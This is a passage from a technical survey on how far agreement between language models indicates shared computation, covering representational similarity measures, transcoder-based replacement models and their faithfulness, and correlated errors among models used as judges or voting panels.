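Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger collections if the number of neighbours stays fixed, but remains stable if that number grows in proportion to the collection.

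Two language models agree more on broad structure than on fine structure. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured the distance between every two texts in each of 16 models and compared the models' rankings of those distances. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but only 0.10 over the closest pairs. Some of this drop is expected, because close pairs cover a narrow range of distances and small differences can easily reorder them. Gröger and colleagues studied which kind of similarity grows with model size, whereas this result concerns which kind is stronger between two models, so the findings don't conflict.

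### Do similar representations go with similar predictions?

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested 24 measures of representational similarity by checking whether they rate models with closer outputs as more similar. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model on the same task with different random seeds, which gave 45 pairs. For each pair, they recorded how often the predictions differed and how far apart the output probabilities were.

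The following table shows rank correlations for two language models that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT is an older model that reads text in both directions, and SmolLM2 is a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters. The SmolLM2 figures and the last row come from Khandait and Gerken's *From Layers to Networks* (2026).

| Measure | BERT: output probabilities | SmolLM2: output probabilities | BERT: accuracy | SmolLM2: accuracy |
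|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Distance correlation, a relative of CKA | 0.51 | 0.57 | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| Ranking of nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Distance correlation over several layers | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Pairs with more similar representations tended to have more similar outputs, but the correlation of 0.48 is moderate and accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in ranks. For BERT, CKA didn't predict which copies had similar accuracy. Comparing accuracy is cruder than comparing outputs, because two copies with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

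The best measure depended on the model. Neighbour ranking had the highest score for BERT's outputs but was nearly useless for SmolLM2's. Khandait and Gerken's proposed method, which combines several layers before comparing models, did best for SmolLM2 but worse than ordinary distance correlation for BERT. It predicted outputs best when it used the deepest layers.

These results don't show how well the measures work for models from different developers. The copies of SmolLM2 all started from the same pretrained weights, and the task had only two possible answers.

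They also seem to conflict with the finding that CKA is higher when answers differ, but Klabunde and colleagues compared many pairs of models on the same inputs, while Usama and Chang compared the same pairs on different groups of questions. Scores from different groups of questions aren't on a common scale. A closer test would be to calculate each of the 91 pairs' agreement rate and CKA over all 800 questions and check whether the two rise together.

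### Distances between predictions

Models can share structure in their outputs even when their predictions for a given prefix differ. Picozzi measured how far apart one model's next-token distributions are after two different prefixes. If these distributions are $p$ and $q$, the Fisher–Rao distance between them is

$$2\arccos\sum_t\sqrt{p(t)\,q(t)},$$

up to a choice of scale. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one prefix and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after another, the distance is 0.44. The maximum is $\pi$, for distributions with no token in common.

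Picozzi calculated the distance between every pair of prefixes in a fixed set and checked whether different models ranked the distances in the same order. For example, two models would match if both predicted more similar continuations for two sentences about capital cities than for one of those sentences and a recipe. This comparison doesn't require the models to share a tokenizer.

Across ten models with up to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for outputs, 0.62 for distances between middle-layer vectors and 0.61 for distances between last-layer vectors. At least 98% of the output correlation remained after controlling for the best n-gram predictor, so common phrases don't explain it.

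A high correlation of this kind doesn't imply a high agreement rate. For models with the same tokenizer, the correlations were 0.76 to 0.83, yet their predictions after the same prefix often differed considerably. The median difference ranged from 0.30 to 0.71 across pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

Distances between internal vectors can change while every prediction stays the same, so the lower figures for those vectors don't prove that models have less in common internally. Picozzi therefore also looked for structure that model families share beyond their output distributions. Only about 9% of the raw overlap remained after comparison with a matched random baseline, and most of that was in a few leading directions.

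Models represent some categories similarly enough that a classifier trained on one model also works on others. One such classifier, which sorted inputs into eight categories of meaning, was right 72% of the time on the model it was trained on and 66% of the time on other models. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

A controlled experiment suggests that the outputs are so alike because they depend mostly on the language the models are trained on. Picozzi trained three architectures on pairs of artificial languages that had the same token frequencies but different rules for which tokens follow which. Changing the language changed the distances between predictions almost exactly as the rules implied, while changing the architecture had little effect.

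### A shared score for "same meaning"

In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) studied how models judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The test pairs share most of their words, like "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". Deng gave six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families both sentences together. For each model, Deng found one direction in the middle-layer vectors that separated pairs with the same meaning from other pairs, then used that direction, unchanged, to score new pairs.

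Scores from different model families had an average rank correlation of 0.834. Much of this agreement is unsurprising, since any two accurate classifiers give high scores to matching pairs. Deng therefore also compared the rankings within the matching pairs and within the non-matching pairs. The correlations were still 0.61 to 0.62, so the models also tended to agree on *how* similar two sentences were. When one model got a pair wrong, another was 2.9 to 5.7 times as likely as usual to get it wrong too.

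This is better evidence of a shared computation than a high CKA, but other explanations are possible. All six directions came from the same labelled examples, and some pairs may have been harder for every model because of how their words were rearranged. The same directions worked less well on pairs of questions from Quora, where the correlation between two models' scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.84.

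The models' answers were much less alike than their internal scores. Deng reports how often a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching pair (chance is 0.5).

| Model | Internal score | Yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.941 | 0.938 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.915 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.897 | 0.614 |

Someone who compared only the answers would conclude that Llama and Mistral could barely do the task. Models can therefore share information even when their agreement rate is low.

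### Similar activations at similar depths

Comparing two models' internals requires deciding which layers correspond. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared every layer of 24 open models on 2,048 web texts, measuring how much each text's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between layers.

A layer can be more similar to a layer of another company's model than to a different layer of its own model. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

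In every pair of models, layers matched best at similar relative depths, so a layer a third of the way through one model usually resembled a layer about a third of the way through the other. The similarities could be superficial. For example, many of the neighbouring texts common to Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

On web text, late layers were as similar across models as early ones, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.274 that Usama and Chang found. The choice of inputs may explain part of the difference. Wolfram and Schein compared the original Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version and found similar vectors at every depth on web text, but much less similarity in the late layers on prompts that gave instructions. Usama and Chang tested instruction-tuned models on questions, so differences in fine-tuning may have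 made the late layers less similar. The models' decision points may also have fallen at different relative depths, in which case Usama and Chang compared layers that don't correspond.

### The same behaviour by partly different steps

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares how two architectures work, using the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share training data and a tokenizer.

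One study compared Pythia and Mamba, language models with different architectures, by breaking their internal vectors into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each Pythia feature was matched to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.681, compared with 0.725 between two Pythia models with different random seeds and 0.806 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Random features scored below 0.2. Changing the architecture made only a little more difference than changing the seed. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token.

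They then studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, a model that uses induction predicts *Klein* after "Marta Klein opened the door. Marta". To find which parts of Mamba are responsible, they ran it on a text and on an altered version with, say, a different surname. They copied individual internal values from the altered run into the original run and recorded how far the score for *Klein* fell.

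A transformer typically does this with two attention heads, which move information between positions. At *Klein*, the first head records that the previous token was *Marta*. At the second *Marta*, the other head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of *Klein*.

Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state. It also links *Marta* to *Klein* and retrieves the link afterward, but it writes the link into its state one position later, when it processes *opened*. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines the two names at that position. Most of the effect came from the state in layer 17 of 24.

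The two models produce the same behaviour by the same general method, but their steps differ in detail. An agreement rate on ordinary text would not reveal the difference, but one on prefixes such as "Marta Klein Marta" might, because no other token comes between *Klein* and the second *Marta*. Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba stores the link late. They compared the two mechanisms by inspection and did not measure how similar they are.

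### Testing for a shared computation

A strong case for shared computation would combine three tests, which the induction example can illustrate.

The first test is whether two models agree on inputs chosen to separate rival explanations. Both might predict *Klein* because that name is common in their training text, so the test should use invented names that appear in neither model's training text. Untrained versions of both models should fail the test.

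The second is a mapping between the models' internal vectors. A researcher would fit a linear map on some inputs and test it on others, preferably in the middle layers, because identical outputs already imply such a map for the last layer under the conditions described earlier. Stitching, which Almudévar and Ortega used, is the functional version of this test. Wu and Khosla add a stricter check. They keep the map fixed and change the sentences given to just one of the models, while preserving many of the words. If the match survives a change in meaning, it probably depended only on the words. Their main comparison used distances between sentences instead of a fitted map. There, the match weakened most when they changed logical scope, such as what a negation applies to.

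The third test is whether equivalent interventions have the same effect in both models. The researcher would replace the part of Pythia's vector that represents *Klein* with the corresponding part from a text about Marta Weber, then use the map to make the same change in Mamba. Both models should then predict *Weber*, while a random change of the same size should not have this effect. Mamba stores the link one token later, so changing both models at *Klein* could fail in Mamba and lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the models have nothing in common.

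None of these studies ran all three tests on the same pair of models. Wang and colleagues came closest by matching features and intervening in Mamba, but they didn't transfer an intervention from one model to the other.

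## What does agreement prove about an interpretable substitute for a model?

Agreement on most prefixes shows that an interpretable substitute reproduces most of the original model's predictions on similar text. It doesn't prove that the two models reach those predictions by the same steps, or that they would still agree on unfamiliar text. Researchers can test the steps more directly by changing the same internal feature in both models and comparing the effects.

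### How a replacement model works

In each layer of a transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and processes each position separately. Many of its hidden units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP but uses only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. For an MLP input $h$, it calculates

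$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ gives each feature's activity and is mostly zeros, and $\hat y$ approximates the MLP's output. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda found that transcoders were at least as interpretable, sparse and faithful as sparse autoencoders in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

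Researchers build a replacement model by swapping every MLP for its transcoder and keeping the original's attention and readout. They run both models on the same prefixes and report top-1 agreement and KL divergence as measures of faithfulness.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The replacement model built from it matched the original's most probable token on 50% of prompts. Ordinary transcoders, which handle one layer each, did worse with the same total number of features.

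For most of their analysis, Ameisen and colleagues used a local replacement model, which is corrected to match the original model on every prompt. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7, they add a fixed error term of 3. They also freeze the attention patterns. The corrected model would match the original even if every transcoder produced zero, so its agreement rate is not evidence of faithfulness. Only the uncorrected version, which Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls a full replacement model, can fail an agreement test.

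A more useful check on a local replacement model is how much of the influence on a prediction passes through features instead of error terms. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence passed through features with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with ordinary transcoders.

### Agreement figures from different prompts

Ameisen and colleagues measured their 50% agreement on a deliberately hard set of tokens. They kept only those the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removes the many tokens that almost any model would get right.

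Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report much higher agreement on much narrower prompts. They studied how Qwen3 models extract facts from a conversation, update stored facts and answer questions from them, using 50 prompts for each task. Each prompt ends with the start of a structured answer, and in the updating task the model only has to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. The replacement for the 0.6-billion-parameter model had 98.7% top-1 agreement, which corresponds to 148 of 150 prompts, and a KL divergence of 0.0004.

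Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, replaced less of the model. They wanted to know what training had changed in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. Their replacement uses the MLPs from before that training and adds to each one a small transcoder, called an adapter, that approximates the change. They measured agreement on 5 million tokens that the reasoning model generated.

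| Model compared with the original | Test tokens | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | General text, correct but uncertain predictions | 50% |
| Transcoders, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B (Mao and colleagues) | 150 memory prompts per model | 98.7% |
| Transcoders, Qwen3 4B and 8B (Mao and colleagues) | 150 memory prompts per model | 97.3% |
| Adapters, from sparsest to densest (Hu and colleagues) | The reasoning model's own text | 86.4–90.8% |

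These rates can't rank the methods. Suppose a replacement model matches the original on 98% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones. It would score 50% on a test of hard tokens alone, but 79% on text where 60% of the tokens are easy. Small samples limit the comparison even within one study. With 150 prompts, the difference between 98.7% and 97.3% is only two prompts.

Every rate also needs a baseline, because a replacement model shares many parts with the original. The model from before reasoning training agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens. Combining its MLPs with the reasoning model's attention and other parts, without any adapters, raised this to 71.5%. Hu and colleagues also retrained those MLPs directly, without requiring the result to be interpretable, and reached 91.5%. The densest adapters reached 90.8%, so they gained 19.3 of the 20 percentage points available above the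 71.5% baseline with that training data.

Mao and colleagues found no detectable features for extracting facts or answering questions in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and they argue that its 98.7% agreement with the replacement rules out poor transcoders as the reason. In describing the measurement, they don't say whether the replacement included error terms. If it did, high agreement would be automatic. Even if it didn't, the original model's attention could have supplied much of the information needed for the right token, so high agreement wouldn't show that the transcoders had captured the relevant features.

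### How errors build up, and which errors matter

Good imitation of each layer doesn't guarantee good imitation of the whole model. A transcoder learns from the original model's internal vectors, but in a full replacement model it receives vectors that earlier transcoders have already distorted. Suppose each of 17 transcoders adds an error of 1%, all in the same direction. The total error is 17% if later layers pass errors on unchanged, 41% if each layer enlarges the existing error by a tenth, and 5% if each shrinks it by a fifth.

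Hu and colleagues tested whether later adapters were hiding large internal errors by compensating for earlier ones. They replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single one, and the KL divergence from the original model was always lower than when they replaced every layer. They conclude that the adapters imitate their own layers and don't hide large errors in this way.

How an imitation's error affects the model's prediction depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Suppose an MLP outputs (3, 1), but later layers use only the second number. An imitation that outputs (3, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses the only number those layers use. One that outputs (0, 1) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the prediction unchanged.

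In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, typically 32 to 128 per token, and set the rest to zero. They then trained a linear map to correct each layer's output. This replacement model reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's. Adding more corrections improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence.

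The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear maps partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas most transcoders are trained only to reconstruct layers. But Hu and colleagues saw a similar difference between two sets of adapters. They trained one set partly by passing the internal vectors of one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalising any change in the prediction. The adapters trained without this penalty still reconstructed internal vectors well, but KL divergence rose when they replaced some of the layers.

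### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict a closing bracket whose partner was at least ten positions back.

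The second layer solves this by attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. To simplify it, Friedman and colleagues altered the vectors that determine where attention goes. One method kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most, and another replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. Both used a sample of 1,000 training sequences, while a third method needed no data and gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

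With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The third method had the opposite fault. It matched the original on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on nesting deeper than either had seen, where the original got about 75% right. So a simplification can match the original on one kind of unfamiliar data but not another.

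Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it didn't fall on Java functions with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. On the characters in these names that the original model predicted correctly, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appeared to copy earlier patterns, the induction described in the previous section.

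A likely reason is that the simplifications kept the features that varied most in the training data. A rough signal, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, may be enough for familiar patterns, but new patterns require finer distinctions that account for little of the variation.

These models were small, and the simplifications were cruder than a transcoder trained on billions of tokens. But transcoders can also fail on unusual input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused it. When they traced the refusal, they found almost nothing but error terms at the scrambled words, so the features couldn't explain where the refusal came from.

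The text a replacement model writes can also become unfamiliar input for it. Hu and colleagues measured 86.4% agreement for their sparsest adapters on text the original model had written. When the replacement answered benchmark questions itself, 12% of its answers degenerated into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the original's. With the densest adapters, the replacement's rate fell to 3.3%.

### Equal outputs and different mechanisms

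In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a transcoder's readable parts might correspond to nothing in the original model, even if the outputs of the two always matched. Testing on more varied prompts would not remove this more basic objection. The students described earlier had a similar problem, since they matched their teacher's answers but lost its concepts.

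Transcoders have to meet a stricter standard than those students because they learn to match every MLP's output, not just the final prediction. Ameisen and colleagues hope this makes transcoders less likely to use different mechanisms from the original model, but say it can't rule this out.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by turning *Dallas* into *Texas* in one layer and *Texas* into *Austin* in a later layer. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a single feature that detects *Dallas* and writes *Texas* at the first layer and *Austin* at the later one. It would reproduce both layers' outputs on this question, but its *Austin* output would not depend on its *Texas* output. Training penalises active features, so it can favour this shortcut, which uses one feature in place of two steps.

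*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* shows that transcoders can match a model's behaviour without reproducing its steps. In a toy model whose true steps are known, they replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a real model. For a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven *Copenhagen* features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into the first layer. Merging them makes the explanation easier to read, but it hides any steps in which *Copenhagen* and *Denmark* features reinforce each other.

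The choice of features can also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close counterpart in the other transcoder, and these accounted for 14% of feature activations. About half of the recurring features were near copies of single neurons in the original model. A feature that appears in only one run may still be useful, but researchers can describe the original model's behaviour without it.

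### Changing the same feature in both models

An intervention test can distinguish some mechanisms that give the same answers on every ordinary prompt. In the Dallas example, replacing *Texas* with *California* halfway through the computation should change the original model's answer to *Sacramento*. The transcoder with the shortcut would still answer *Austin*, because its answer comes directly from *Dallas*.

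Anthropic researchers made this change in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model did answer "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this better evidence than agreement because the result came from the original model. A replacement that misrepresented the original's steps would tend to predict effects that don't occur. Šekrst and Geld add that the evidence still depends partly on the transcoder, which supplied the *Texas* and *California* features.

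Ameisen and colleagues also tested interventions more systematically. They removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared its effect on later features with the influence the local replacement model predicted. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72.

They then made the same changes to the internal vectors of both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects diverged further with each layer. Larger transcoders, which had higher top-1 agreement, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test. A higher agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee a better account of the original model's steps.

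Some interventions are almost certain to succeed. If feature A feeds directly into feature B, suppressing A must weaken B when attention is frozen, because the prediction and the test use the same fixed connection. It is more informative to test whether the change in B then affects feature C and the final answer as predicted. The strength of the intervention also matters. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push a feature well below zero, not just switch it off, before the original model's answer changed, and they suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

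Hu and colleagues intervened on a behaviour that lasts for thousands of tokens, the reasoning model's tendency to hesitate with words such as *wait*. They identified 5,623 adapter features, 2.5% of the total, that seemed to cause it. Removing them from the replacement model reduced the frequency of *wait* from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of its answers. Accuracy didn't fall on three of the four benchmarks. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

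They then suppressed the same features in the original reasoning model. Subtracting their full contribution made the model incoherent, so they subtracted half. Its answers also became shorter, but accuracy fell more than in the replacement. The features clearly affect hesitation in both models, but the difference in how much had to be subtracted suggests that the replacement doesn't exactly capture how the original hesitates.

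Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder and the MLP it imitates respond to very small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 means the responses have the same pattern, the similarity was only about 0.3 for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Features that resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features scored about 0.05 on their own. A transcoder can therefore learn what a layer outputs without learning how that output changes when the input does. They tested larger interventions only in a few case studies.

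Passing an intervention test would show that changing the direction affects the original model's behaviour, and that the replacement model predicts the effect for the prompts and strengths tested. It wouldn't show that the original uses the direction as a single unit. The *Texas* feature might combine separate signals for the state, its oil industry and its climate, with only the state signal leading to *Austin*. Swapping the whole feature for *California* would still produce *Sacramento*. To check this, researchers would have to change each signal separately and see whether only the state signal changes the answer.

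## What does agreement between models tell an evaluator?

When several models give the same answer, an evaluator can be more confident that it is right, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Models share many mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. This matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness, uses one model to grade another, or lets a panel of models vote.

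### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 64/68 = 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 12%, so a shared answer is right 86% of the time. If they always fail together, a shared answer is right 80% of the time, and the second model adds no information.

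Asking one model the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness, because the model can repeat its mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 265,000 sampled answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement among a model's answers was weak evidence that they were right. It was most useful for mid-tier models, whose answers still varied, and least reliable for an overconfident frontier model.

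In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model missed, it overstates the agreement, because a single model always matches itself.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and it beat their average accuracy of about 75%. But if 15 models with 75% accuracy made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, so shared mistakes made the vote much less accurate.

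At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% figure as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence for that.

Some shared "mistakes" come from flaws in the test. A few of the hardest legal questions were about a document the models hadn't received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* likewise attributes the near-unanimous wrong answers described earlier to flaws in the test. When nearly every model gives the same answer and it doesn't match the answer key, an evaluator should check the key.

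Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation in errors between pairs of models was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

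Much of the 0.77 could come from how Spiro defines an error, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two models issue unrelated random forecasts around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error, and the forecast contributes 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29 = 0.86 even though the forecasts are unrelated. Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would avoid this, much as Qian and colleagues compared images within each category.

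The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These models are now old, and newer ones may have different biases.

### Estimating shared errors without an answer key

Evaluators most need to know about shared errors when they have no correct answers to check against. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether the same claims are true. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

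$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The false-agreement rate is the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the rate is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing both models' error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

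This explains why choosing a checker from another model family helped so little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes to read each model's verdict from its internal vectors. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than checking who made the models.

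One method for finding shared errors without labels uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, even if the evaluator doesn't know which claim is false. The rate at which this happens is therefore a lower limit on the rate of false agreement.

The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The method finds those 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. A model that never contradicts itself can still share errors with another model, but the method will not find them.

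On three of the datasets, Gorbett and colleagues looked at the pairs of claims in which both models accepted at least one of the same claims. Both models accepted the false claim in 8% to 37% of these pairs, depending on the dataset, and the method could certify 2% to 11% without labels. Half of the test claims were false by design, so the risk would be lower where most claims are true.

They also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be shared errors. On familiar data, it ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets, this fell to about 65%. Using both models' internal vectors worked no better than using one model's, and a probe trained only to recognise true claims reached 90% on familiar data. Shared errors apparently had no distinctive sign, so the best way to find them was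 to judge more accurately whether claims were true.

### Models as judges of other models

If an evaluator has no answer key and uses a judge model's answers instead, a model's score is its agreement rate with the judge. That score equals the model's true accuracy, plus the share of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, minus the share that only the evaluated model gets right.

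In the following invented example, a judge is 80% accurate. When the judge and another model are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time, which is the average Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Only the evaluated model right | 4% | 12% |
| Score from the judge | 65.6% | 82.8% |

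The judge overrates the weaker model because it accepts mistakes that the two share. It underrates the stronger model because it marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own is wrong. A true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to about 17, and a model that copied the judge exactly would score 100%.

Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, treating their answers as the key for scoring other models on the leaderboards. Every judge inflated the scores of less accurate models and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers.

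A judge that reads another model's answer, instead of just comparing it with its own, might notice mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues tested this kind of judging with nine judges and 39 models. The models answered 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without a reference solution. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which the researchers used to calculate each model's true accuracy and its CAPA with each judge.

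Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B, however, was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, at 51% compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Part of the 0.84 correlation arises because more accurate models earn higher scores and resemble capable judges more. After controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and tended to be higher for smaller judges. Goel and colleagues compare the effect to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves, but it can also arise without favouritism. A judge that relies on its own knowledge and makes the same mistake as the model will accept the wrong answer. The experiment can't establish that similarity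 causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

Agreement among judges can also make them look more accurate than they are. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three current models diagnosed why students were struggling in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between any two models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found a wider gap. When OLMo 2 32B compared pairs of replies to hate speech, its average kappa was 0.39 with 11 other models and 0.11 with experts, although it agreed with the experts better than any other judge. A low kappa with people may partly reflect disagreement among the people, but agreement between models doesn't resolve that disagreement.

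### How many votes does a panel have?

People often use several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. If $n$ judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of $r$, averaging their verdicts reduces the noise as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

unrelated judges would. This is the number of effective votes. Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.44 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the number above $1/r$, which is 2.3 in this case.

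The correlation of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families chose the better of two responses. In the paper's main experiment, the same models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation in that experiment was 0.391, which gives the nine models 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

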